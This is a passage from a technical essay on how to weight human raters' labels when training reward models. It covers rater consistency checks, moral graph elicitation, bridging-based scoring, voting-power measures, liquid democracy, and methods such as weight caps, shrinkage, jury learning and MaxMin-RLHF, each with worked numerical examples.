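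Inconsistency can have several causes. The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange with the same model. They classified 25 as answers with no real opinion behind them, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as mistakes in doing the task and one as a real but unsettled view. These classifications depended on their judgement of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content. For example, they saw no plausible reason to score a polite greeting differently on different days, but a rater might do so after seeing better or worse replies.

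### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed?

Ghafouri and colleagues used a second measure to study the effect on harm ratings. They asked three language models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the theme labels that all three models chose. They then measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, compared with random sets of prompts scored by the same person:

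$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of rater } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the same size}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers treat low ratios as a sign of stable preferences.

The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, scored prompts as more harmful by an average of 13.19 points out of 100. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are the same size, dropping the inconsistent half raises the overall average by about 6.6 points.

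The paper also reports that filtering changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

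Even 11.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would change if the developer removed a random half of the raters. Many prompts in PluriHarms are also close calls by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and aimed to take 84% of the final set from the middle of that range, where people disagree more. Ordinary training data, with more clear-cut cases, might produce fewer changed verdicts.

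The measure is also a poor fit for PluriHarms, because prompts on the same theme are supposed to differ in harmfulness. Suppose two people each score five prompts about privacy and five about money, and both sets range from harmless to dangerous. The first person scores each set 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and gets an inconsistency ratio of about 1.1, slightly worse than random. The second gives every privacy prompt 80 and every money prompt 40, and gets a ratio of zero, the best possible, even though the first person seems to have read the prompts more carefully.

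Some of the apparently consistent raters may therefore be people who treat whole topics as harmful. This could partly explain their higher harm scores, although the published averages can't show how much of the gap it explains. Removing the less consistent raters would make the reward model stricter, and a developer might mistake that for better data quality.

Li and colleagues instead interpret variation in the same ratings as evidence of real differences between people. They found that raters with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Safety models predicted people's ratings better when adapted to individual raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so their filter wouldn't obviously exclude one demographic group. However, it would still remove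 permissive raters more often than others.

A single consistency weight for each rater also fits these results poorly, because in Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between raters account for only about 11% of the random variation in inconsistency, while differences between themes account for about half. A rater may have settled views on self-harm but hardly any on financial advice.

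### How far consistency can stand in for accuracy

Exact repeats avoid the problem with themes. Suppose a rater answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability $p$ and makes a fresh, independent judgement each time. The chance of giving the same answer twice is

$$c=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

A rater with 90% accuracy repeats the same answer 82% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy repeats it 52% of the time. But a rater with only 10% accuracy also repeats the same answer 82% of the time. As with estimates from labels alone, the developer can tell that the 90% and 10% raters are both following some pattern but can't tell which one is usually right.

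Real raters don't judge afresh each time, so someone with a fixed misconception can repeat the same wrong answer and get a perfect consistency score. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about interpretation. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, and repeating the questions won't reveal that they interpret the word differently.

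Inconsistency can also come from careful thought. One PRISM rater gave 87 and then 54 to a model that declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model. The reply could seem fair one day and evasive another. Ghafouri and colleagues classify this as a preference formed on the spot. They suggest interpreting such answers with caution, but excluding or giving less weight to answers with no opinion behind them. A simple consistency score does not distinguish between these two kinds of answer.

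Repeating questions is fairly cheap. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. They recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. They also suggest at least 15–20 repeats per rater. Even with 20 repeats, the standard error for someone who is consistent 80% of the time is about nine percentage points, so small differences between raters are weak evidence that one is more consistent than another.

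The researchers also propose multiplying each rater's part of the training loss by a reliability score based on these checks, but they say it is an open question whether this would improve a reward model. For now, the evidence better supports using repeated questions to find careless raters and badly worded tasks than using them to rank all raters by the quality of their judgement.

### Voting on which value is wiser

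Raters could also judge one another's values directly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a method for this called moral graph elicitation. It ranks values instead of people, so participants don't need to know who proposed each one. The method has four steps:

1. A chatbot interviews participants about how an AI system should answer a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about abortion. It asks what they pay attention to when they make similar choices.
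2. The chatbot writes a "values card" that lists these considerations, and the participant edits it.
3. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants read three of these stories and say whether each person became wiser.
4. If a majority agrees that the second value is wiser in that context, the researchers draw an arrow to it from the first. The resulting network is the moral graph.

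The researchers call a new value "wiser" only if it clarifies what really mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. They take this idea from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, and they don't assume that any ultimate moral rule exists.

The researchers choose the winning values with PageRank, the algorithm that Google originally used to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that ranks highly. Suppose four values each have an arrow to value A, and A has the only arrow to value D. With PageRank's usual settings, D wins with a score of 0.36 to A's 0.33, because most of A's support passes to D.

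Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The participants produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not rank first.

The researchers also looked for signs that the method identifies expertise. For the abortion question, they treated women who had considered an abortion as having relevant experience. One value from this group, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. This is encouraging because nobody had to define the experts in advance, but it is only one example, and the researchers still used their own idea of expertise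 to judge it a success.

The method is less circular than scoring raters by agreement with the majority, since a value can win with few direct votes. But each arrow still depends on a majority vote, often among few people. Five hundred people reading three stories each make about 1,500 judgements, so the 100 arrows have at most 15 judgements each on average. In the example with A and D, a few people's answers about one story could decide the winner.

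GPT-4 also strongly influences those answers. It writes the stories, and the researchers designed its instructions so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A participant who says yes may be recognising a wiser value or responding to a persuasive story. Researchers could test this by having the model write an equally persuasive story in which the person moves in the opposite direction, then seeing whether participants still prefer the same value. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to bias in the model.

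High satisfaction doesn't resolve this concern, because people can feel well represented by a process that has steered them. A developer who gave extra weight to the people whose values won would partly reward those whose views GPT-4 could express well.

### Counting agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes lets users of X (formerly Twitter) add context to posts. Users rate whether a proposed note is helpful, and the system favours notes supported by people who usually disagree. Klingefjord and colleagues describe this principle, known as bridging, as giving more weight to broad support across different groups than to the total number of votes.

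The core of the scoring method is a formula that predicts how user $u$ will rate note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $f_u$ is the user's position on the main line of disagreement among raters. $f_n$ describes which side the note appeals to. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal regardless of side, and the system shows notes whose $i_n$ is high enough. It estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics.

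Suppose 70 users belong to one camp and 30 to the other, with positions of +1 and −1. All 70 find the first note helpful and none of the 30 do, while 60% of each camp find the second note helpful. The first note wins a head count by 70 votes to 60. In a simplified version of the formula, without $\mu$, $i_u$ or the penalties that keep the numbers small, the second note wins because its general appeal is 0.6 and the first note's is 0.5.

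In this simplified version, a note's general appeal is the average of the two camps' approval rates. Each camp has half the influence, so a user in the smaller camp counts about 2.3 times (70/30) as much as a user in the larger one. The weight depends on which camp a person belongs to, not on the quality of their judgement.

Bridging handles the earlier example of the religious jokes better than the Dawid–Skene method. Six raters accepted the jokes and four did not. With the six at +1 and the four at −1, bridging gives each joke a general appeal of 0.5, compared with 1 for the answers that everyone accepted. The reward model could then learn that the jokes are divisive.

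Community Notes brings back some circularity when it scores raters. It measures how often a user's ratings match the verdicts that notes eventually receive, removes users who score poorly, and fits the formula again. The first round of verdicts therefore helps decide whose ratings count in the next.

Agreement between camps is also a poor test of truth when both camps share a misconception. A correct note can also fail because one side refuses to accept it. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that, when applied to values, bridging tends to favour vague principles. They cite one from an earlier public consultation that asks for the response with the most good qualities.

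The formula also uses only the main line of disagreement. If most disputes follow party politics, it does not treat a religious minority split evenly between left and right as a separate group. The minority's objections then lower an answer's score only in proportion to its numbers, as in a head count.

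## How much control does a set of weights give to a few raters?

Quality scores produce a list of weights, whether they come from a test, repeated questions or other people's opinions. A developer can check whether a few raters are in control by looking at how much of the weight each person has, how many people effectively share it, or how often one person's vote decides the result. These measures can give very different results, which can change again in training because fitting a reward model is different from holding a vote.

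### Weight and power can come apart

A rater's share of the weight is their own weight divided by the total. If the shares are $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the effective number of raters is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Five raters with equal weight give an effective number of 5, and one rater with all the weight gives 1. This formula measures only how evenly the weight is spread, whereas the earlier formula for correlated raters measures how much independent evidence a group supplies.

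The Banzhaf index measures voting power. Imagine that everyone else votes yes or no by tossing a coin. Rater $i$'s index is the probability that changing their vote would change the result. To calculate it, list the winning coalitions, which are the groups with enough weight to pass a proposal. Rater $i$ is a swing voter in a winning coalition that would lose without them. If this is true of $|W_i|$ coalitions, the index is

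$$B_i=\frac{|W_i|}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

Dividing each rater's index by the sum of everyone's gives their share of the voting power.

In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) illustrate the difference between weight and power with three voters who have 5, 4 and 1 votes. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, the second voter has four times the third's weight but the same power, because neither can block a proposal the first supports without the other. Each has a Banzhaf index of 1/4, compared with 3/4 for the first voter.

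The table applies all three measures to the panel of five under log-odds weights, and to some variations on it.

| Raters' accuracies | Best rater's share of weight | Effective number | Best rater's Banzhaf index | Best rater's share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 52% | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 88%, 70%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 49% | 3.2 | 87.5% | 64% |
| 90%, 90%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 39% | 3.1 | 50% | 29% |
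| Any, with equal weights | 20% | 5.0 | 37.5% | 20% |

In the first panel, the best rater has 52% of the weight and all the power. The other four can never change a result, even though the panel's effective number is 3.0, as if about three people shared control. The panel with two 90% raters has almost the same effective number but no dictator. Each of its 60% raters has only 7% of the weight but 14% of the power, because the 60% raters decide the result when the two 90% raters disagree.

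If the best rater's accuracy is 88% instead of 90%, their share of the weight falls by less than three percentage points, but their share of the power falls from 100% to 64%. A developer who checks only weight shares or the effective number could therefore miss a dictator. A weighted majority vote has a dictator if one rater has more than half the weight.

The Banzhaf index treats votes as independent coin tosses, so it doesn't account for raters who always vote together. In a head count of five people, three raters who trained together and always agree decide every question, although the index gives each of them only 20% of the power. To measure a group's control, the developer should treat its members as one voter with their combined weight.

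### From votes to trained models

The best rater's control over a trained model depends on where the developer applies the weights. If the developer takes a weighted vote on each comparison and trains only on the winning answer, every training label is the best rater's choice. If the developer applies the weights in the Bradley–Terry loss instead, the other four raters' labels still affect the scores.

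Wojtowicz and colleagues provide a way to analyse the second case. They describe each output by a list of features, such as how detailed or cautious it is, and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these features. For a choice $z$ between two outputs, let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in their features. A model with parameters $\theta$ picks the first output with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$. The model's impact vector is

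$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\big]$$

where the average is over the choices the model faces in use. The vector records how much more of each feature people receive than they would if the model chose at random.

Suppose the first output has one more unit of detail and one less unit of caution, and the model picks it 80% of the time. The impact is 0.3 more units of detail and 0.3 fewer units of caution. Someone who values detail at 2 and caution at 1 gains $0.3\times2-0.3\times1=0.3$, while someone who values detail at 1 and caution at 3 loses 0.6. A model's effect on each person depends only on this impact vector and that person's values, so two models with the same impact vector are, on average, equally good for each person, even if they answer individual requests differently.

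Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary pooled training has the same impact as a lottery that picks a rater for each choice and follows that rater's answer. Each rater's chance of being picked equals their share of the training labels on choices of that kind. As in the Borda theorem, the labels' gradients sum to zero at the best fit, so the outputs the model chooses have the same average features as those the raters chose.

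A rater who supplies 5% of the labels therefore has, on average, a 5% chance of deciding each request. Weights in the loss change the odds as extra labels would. Under log-odds weights, the lottery would pick the best rater in the panel of five 52% of the time. That rater would no longer decide every request, but the lottery would give the right answer only 77% of the time, compared with 90% for the best rater alone and 81.6% for a head count.

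The result depends on several assumptions:

- The fixed features capture everything people care about, and utility is linear in them.
- The model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training.
- Training reaches the best fit without an extra penalty on large parameters, which would shift the impact.

The lottery uses the same odds on every request only if each rater's share of the labels is also the same for every kind of comparison. Otherwise, a rater who labels 2% of the dataset but half of the medical questions has half the control over medical answers. A developer who calculates shares only for the whole dataset would miss this.

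The researchers also define a measure closer to the swing vote, which is the change in everyone's welfare when the developer gives slightly more weight to one rater's label on one comparison. This change equals the difference between the rater's and the model's probabilities of choosing the first output, multiplied by how much welfare changes when training makes the model more likely to choose that output. A rater who already agrees with the model therefore has no marginal effect, whatever their weight, while one who disagrees on a comparison that influences many other answers can have a large effect with very little weight.

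### How strong optimisation removes the lottery

The lottery result assumes that the final model chooses between outputs with the probabilities the reward model predicts. Developers usually train the model to favor high-scoring outputs more strongly than that, and Halpern and colleagues warn that this can magnify small errors in the reward model.

Suppose raters with a share $s$ of the weight prefer output A, the rest prefer B, and the original model is equally likely to produce either. If the reward model matches the labels exactly, A's score is higher by $\ln(s/(1-s))$. After training with strength $\beta$, the odds of A over B are

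$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, these are the lottery's odds. As $\beta$ grows, the model approaches a weighted majority vote, in which any lead is enough to win. The table shows how often the model produces the best rater's choice when the other four raters all disagree.

| Training strength $\beta$ | Best rater's choice | Other four raters' choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
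| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 50 | 96% | 4% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The best rater has the same weight in every row. With strong enough training, this rater becomes a dictator again, even though the developer put the weights in the loss and kept everyone's labels. The lottery is therefore a better guide when training is gentle, and the Banzhaf index is a better guide when training is strong.

Strong training can also give control to a rater with little weight if the other raters guess or cancel each other out. Suppose one rater has 10% of the weight and always prefers A, while the other labels split evenly. A receives 55% of the weighted labels. The model produces A 55% of the time with $\beta=1$, 88% of the time with $\beta=10$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta=50$. If many raters have no real opinion on a topic, a few who do could determine how the model handles it.

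This affects welfare as well as accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that scaling up a model's parameters, which makes its choices more decisive, helps people who tend to share the model's preferences and harms those who tend to have the opposite ones.

These calculations ignore the fact that a real reward model shares parameters across topics, which can spread a lead on one topic to others or erase it. They also ignore doubts about how well score gaps reflect the size of a majority.

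### Small differences can build up over time

Some weighting schemes update a rater's weight after every question. A well-known method, multiplicative weights, gives every rater the same starting weight and multiplies it by a fixed factor, such as 0.9, each time that rater makes a mistake. Suppose rater A is wrong 10% of the time and rater B 12% of the time.

| Questions answered | A's typical mistakes | B's typical mistakes | A's share of the weight |
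|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 12 | 55% |
| 500 | 50 | 60 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 120 | 89% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 240 | 98.5% |

The ratio of A's weight to B's after $T$ questions is typically $0.9^{-0.02T}$, which grows without limit. Log-odds weights based on the same records would instead settle at about 52% for A and 48% for B.

Luck can also lead the method to give more weight to B, the worse rater, at least for a while. If the two raters' errors are independent, there is a nearly 30% chance that B has made fewer mistakes than A after 100 questions, and about a 7% chance after 1,000.

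With a third rater who, like B, is wrong 12% of the time, the log-odds rule gives the same result as a head count. It is right 96.4% of the time if the three raters' errors are independent. Under multiplicative weights, A typically outweighs the other two combined after about 330 questions. A then decides every answer, so accuracy falls to 90%.

The method does this because it is designed to perform nearly as well as the best single rater, without knowing in advance who that is, rather than the best combination of raters. Using a gentler factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9 only delays the problem, and A would typically still become a dictator after about 3,450 questions. Multiplicative weights suit a developer who wants to find one good source of answers, but they are a poor choice for a panel whose members correct each other's mistakes.

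### When better predictions win control over values

So far, raters with better records have gained more control over questions that have right answers. Critch (2017) shows in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a similar process can shift control over goals. He considers two parties who build a machine together but have different beliefs and goals. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, one that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for the other, when each party judges the policy by its own beliefs.

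In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Splitting the cake would give each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects $0.9\times30=27$, so both prefer this policy. It works like a bet on the cake's colour, even though neither of them cares about the colour itself.

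A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is below one third, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Between one third and two thirds they split it, and above two thirds Alice gets it all. Critch proves that the weights must change with what the robot observes. After observations $o$, following actions $a$, a Pareto-optimal policy chooses its next action to maximise

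$$w_1P_1(o\mid do(a))\,E_1[U_1]+w_2P_2(o\mid do(a))\,E_2[U_2]$$

Here $P_j(o\mid do(a))$ is the probability party $j$ assigned to those observations if the machine took those actions, and $E_j[U_j]$ is the utility party $j$ would now expect. With equal starting weights, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Her share of the total weight rises to 90%, which is enough for the robot to give her everything.

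The shift builds up as it does under multiplicative weights. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and Alice assigns it a 60% chance each time while Bob assigns it 55%. After 100 observations, Alice's goals typically have 62% of the weight. After 1,000, they have more than 99%, even if the event is irrelevant to what either of them wants.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the result as a generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem, which applies when everyone has the same beliefs. If Alice and Bob always make the same predictions, observations multiply both weights by the same amount, so their relative priority never changes.

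This seems to conflict with the earlier case for letting expertise affect the weights on beliefs but not on tastes. A policy that is Pareto-optimal by the parties' own beliefs has to give more control over goals to those who predict better. But the cake bet, like the duel, is a case of spurious unanimity, since Alice and Bob both favour it only because they disagree about the colour. Giving the whole cake to one person produces 30 units of utility, while splitting it produces 40. If they shared any estimate of the colour, their expected utilities from the bet would add up to 30, so at least one of them would prefer to split.

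The theorem also assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and continue to disagree. Critch notes that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, since she would have reason to learn from him. He also says that Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee a fair agreement, because a policy that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal.

For raters, the result is better read as a warning than a recommendation, because they haven't agreed to stake their influence over a model's values on their predictions. A developer who keeps one running score per rater and uses it for every kind of question would make their influence depend on their predictions anyway.

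### When people choose whom to trust

Weights can also come from the participants themselves. In liquid democracy, each person either votes directly or passes their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. This avoids a central test, but it can still concentrate control in a few raters.

Kling and colleagues studied the German Pirate Party's use of LiquidFeedback, an online platform where members can delegate their votes to each other, from 2010 to 2013. The 13,836 registered users made 14,964 delegations and cast almost half a million votes on 6,517 proposals. Most voters received no delegations, but a few "super-voters" received many, and only 38 people ever had more than 100. The distribution became more unequal over time. People and their chosen delegates had agreed on 61% of earlier votes, compared with 51% for random pairs, so shared opinions only partly explain whom people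 chose.

Even so, 84.9% of the results would have been the same without any delegations. When super-voters could have decided a vote alone, they reversed the result only about a third of the time. Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters used their power responsibly and helped stabilise the system, but add that nothing guarantees this will continue.

The 84.9% figure is weak evidence that delegates had little control. In the panel of five, letting the best rater decide every question gives a different answer from a head count on only 19% of questions, even though that rater has complete control. People who usually agree will usually get the same result whoever is in charge, so only their disagreements show how much control each person has.

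The Banzhaf index understated how often super-voters could decide a vote. It assumes that people are equally likely to vote either way, but on this platform they approved about 71% of proposals, and proposals typically needed two thirds to pass, so many votes were closer to the threshold than they would be under that assumption. A developer with past labels could get a better estimate by removing each rater's votes in turn and counting how many results change, or could have changed.

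*The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) argues that super-voters also reduce the system's perceived legitimacy and may be more exposed to bribery. It points out that people can delegate informally by copying someone else's ballot. The recorded weights would then look equal even though one person had much of the control. Raters who copy a respected colleague's labels would create the same problem.

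People may also choose delegates because others have already chosen them. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, simulated 150 voters who arrived one at a time and could delegate to people who had themselves delegated. When voters could see earlier choices, nearly all the voting power went to one person, and the effective number of delegates fell to about 1. When choices stayed hidden until the count, the effective number was about 10 and the largest share of voting power was 24%.

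These figures depend on how strongly people follow the crowd in the model. Li and Pournaras have no experimental data to calibrate this, so they report results for a range of values. In a simpler version, where delegates couldn't pass votes on, fairly strong herding raised the most popular delegate's share of first-choice delegations from 14% to 64%. But the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, rose only from 0.44 to 0.48 across all voters, because many people still voted directly.

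With still stronger herding, one delegate received 94% of first-choice delegations, and accuracy, measured by agreement with what the simulated voters wanted, fell from 0.83 to 0.76. The winning delegate had often gained an early lead, so the result depended partly on the order in which people arrived.

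## Can a few raters' control be limited without losing accuracy?

When a set of weights gives a few raters too much control, a developer can limit their control in several ways. A cap sets the largest share of the total weight that one rater may hold. Other methods pull all the weights towards the average, reserve places for groups, or guarantee that the finished model treats nobody too badly. A cap barely reduces accuracy on the panel of five, but it reduces accuracy a great deal on some other panels.

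### Capping the best rater

The five raters have accuracies of 90%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 60%, and log-odds weights let the best one decide everything. Suppose the developer uses weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 instead. The best rater now needs the support of one other rater, and the other four can win by uniting. The panel is right if the best rater and at least one other are right, or if the best rater is wrong and the other four are all right:

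$$0.9\times(1-0.3\times0.4^3)+0.1\times(0.7\times0.6^3)=0.898$$

The capped panel is right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the dictator and 81.6% for a head count. The best rater holds 43% of the weight and 64% of the voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index.

The cap lowers accuracy so little because it changes the answer on only 3.2% of questions, those where the other four raters all disagree with the best one. The best rater is right on 53% of these, so overruling that rater is wrong only slightly more often than it is right.

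A cap also limits the damage if the best rater's score is wrong. If this rater's true accuracy is 60%, the dictatorship is right 60.0% of the time, the capped rule 64.9% and a head count 71.7%. For a true accuracy of $a$, the capped rule is right with probability $0.151+0.830a$ and a head count with probability $0.518+0.331a$. A head count is therefore more accurate than the capped rule when $a$ is below about 74%. The dictatorship is more accurate than the capped rule when $a$ is above 88.7%.

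Suppose the developer thinks the best rater is either 90% or 60% accurate. Removing the cap improves the panel's expected accuracy only if the developer is at least 96% sure that the higher figure is right. To choose the capped rule over a head count, the developer needs to be only 46% sure of the higher figure.

The table shows what happens if the developer starts from log-odds weights and lowers any weight that exceeds the cap.

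| Cap on one rater's share of the weight | Weights with the same effect | Accuracy if the best rater is 90% accurate | Accuracy if the best rater is 60% accurate | Best rater's share of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 38% to just under 50% | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 89.8% | 64.9% | 64% |
| 25% to 38% | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 85.0% | 71.8% | 29% |
| 20% to 25% | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 81.6% | 71.7% | 20% |

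Lowering the cap from 49% to 39% changes no decisions, but lowering it further to 37% reduces accuracy by almost five percentage points and cuts the best rater's share of the power by more than half. A developer should therefore check how a cap changes the panel's decisions before choosing one.

### Why other panels pay more

The small cost is a fact about these five accuracies. Suppose one rater would be a dictator, and a cap allows the others to win only when they all agree. If the dictator's accuracy is $a$ and the others' are $p_i$, and their errors are independent, the cap lowers accuracy by

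$$a\prod_i(1-p_i)-(1-a)\prod_i p_i$$

The first term is the chance that the others wrongly overrule the best rater, and the second is the chance that they correct a mistake. For the panel of five, the terms are 1.7% and 1.5%, so they nearly cancel. For a panel with one rater who is 99% accurate and four who are 55% accurate, the terms are 4.1% and 0.1%. The cap lowers accuracy there from 99.0% to 95.0%, which makes errors five times as common.

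Small panels can lose even more accuracy. With three raters who are 90%, 60% and 60% accurate, any cap below one half on each rater's share of the total weight turns the weighted vote into a head count, and accuracy falls from 90% to 79.2%.

Capping individual weights can reduce accuracy even more when raters' errors are correlated, because it can shift control from the best rater to a weaker bloc. Suppose the four weaker raters in the panel of five always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. Under the capped weights they have four of the seven votes, so they decide every question and the panel is right only 60% of the time.

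Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, gives a more general result for very large groups. Weights range from 1 to some maximum $W$ and rise with accuracy, apart from measurement error. If some voters are better than chance and errors are independent, the weighted majority almost certainly reaches the right answer as the group grows, even if the average voter is worse than chance. This requires weights that follow accuracy closely enough and a large enough $W$.

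The second requirement restricts how tight the cap can be. Suppose one rater in ten is right 70% of the time and the rest 40% of the time. The better raters must outweigh the pull of the others towards the wrong answer. If they have a weight of $W$ and everyone else has a weight of 1, this means

$$0.1\times W\times(0.7-0.3)>0.9\times(0.6-0.4)$$

so $W$ must be above 4.5. With a cap of 4, a very large group would almost certainly be wrong. The better tenth needs more than a third of the total weight, and a developer can't know this without already having a fair idea of how accurate everyone is.

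### Shrinking the weights towards equality

Shrinkage moves every weight part of the way towards the average. If $\bar w$ is the average weight and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, rater $k$'s new weight is

$$w_k'=(1-\lambda)w_k+\lambda\bar w$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives a head count. On the panel of five, shrinking the log-odds weights by about 5% removes the dictator. Shrinking them by more than that, up to 53%, gives the same decisions as weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Between 53% and 68%, the decisions match those from weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and above 68% they match a head count. The caps produced the same four rules, with the same accuracies.

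Shrinkage and caps differ more when the developer gets the weights from test scores. The Bayesian weights described earlier already shrink towards a common value, but shrink less as raters answer more test questions. The table uses the earlier prior with $\alpha=7$ and $\beta=3$, and assumes that each rater's test score equals their true accuracy.

| Test questions per rater | Best rater's weight | Other four raters' total weight | Panel's accuracy |
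|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.39 | 2.70 | 85.0% |
| 100 | 2.01 | 2.18 | 89.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.18 | 2.08 | 90.0% |

With 1,000 questions, the best rater again decides every result. Bayesian shrinkage protects against unreliable scores, so it has less effect as the scores become more reliable. A developer who objects to one person deciding everything, however accurate that person is, needs a cap on each rater's weight.

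### Reserving seats for groups

Neither method stops several like-minded raters from deciding together. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer set the influence of whole groups. Their system works in four steps:

1. It learns to predict how each person who labelled the dataset would judge a new example.
2. The developer designs a jury by giving seats to people with chosen characteristics.
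3. The system repeatedly fills those seats with people from the dataset who fit, and predicts each juror's verdict.
4. It averages the verdicts within each jury and reports the median of these averages, so an unusual jury has little effect.

Reserving seats for a group is another way to weight its members. If a group makes up 10% of the raters and gets 25% of the seats, each member counts three times as much as someone outside the group. Reserved seats guarantee that a group won't lose its share by disagreeing with everyone else. In the earlier example of religious jokes, the Dawid–Skene procedure cut the four dissenters' share of the weight from 40% to 4%. With four reserved seats out of ten, they would keep their 40%.

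Four seats still aren't enough to win, because every jury would have six members who accept the jokes and four who don't. When groups disagree along clear lines like this, whoever allocates the seats decides the verdict. If the developer gave six seats to the dissenters' group, the verdict would be reversed even though nobody had changed their mind.

Reserved seats can also reduce accuracy on factual questions. A jury of five clinicians, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, reaches the right answer by majority vote 99.1% of the time. If three of the seats go to members of the public who are right 60% of the time, accuracy falls to 87.7%. Reserving seats is therefore a poor choice for checking a dose, but clinicians have no such advantage in deciding how much risk patients should accept.

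*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses juries to choose answers while a model is running. Each juror is a small reward model that represents one person. The jurors rank several candidate answers, and Freedman uses instant-runoff voting to pick the winner because language models often produce near-identical answers, which could otherwise split the votes of like-minded jurors.

Freedman tests the system with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and gives each century equal representation on the jury. In the simulation, 75% of the 16th-century people and 50% of the 20th-century people are traditionalist, and 30% of the 21st-century people are conservative. These more traditional people would make up about 52% of jurors on average, compared with 30% if all jurors came from the 21st century. Giving groups equal representation therefore doesn't remove the developer's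 influence, because the developer chooses the groups.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can also look at how well the finished model serves each group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, trains a separate reward model for each group and then looks for the policy that does best for whichever group it serves worst. If $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model, the objective is

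$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\tau D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

where the last term penalises drift from the original model $\pi_0$. The method takes its justification from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which maximises the minimum utility of all individuals. But the objective applies to groups, so it gives no protection to someone whom the model treats badly but whose group is doing well on average.

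A group's size doesn't affect this objective. Suppose 90% of people want output A and 10% want output B, and each group's reward model scores that group's preferred output 1 and the other 0. If we ignore the penalty, the best policy produces each output half the time, so each member of the minority has nine times as much influence as a member of the majority.

The result also depends on where each group's scores start. A Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of a group's scores leaves the model's predictions unchanged but can change which group looks worst off.

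| Minority's scores for A and B | Predicted chance that a minority member picks B | How often the best policy produces A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 73% | 50% |
| −1 and 0 | 73% | Never |
| 1 and 2 | 73% | Always |

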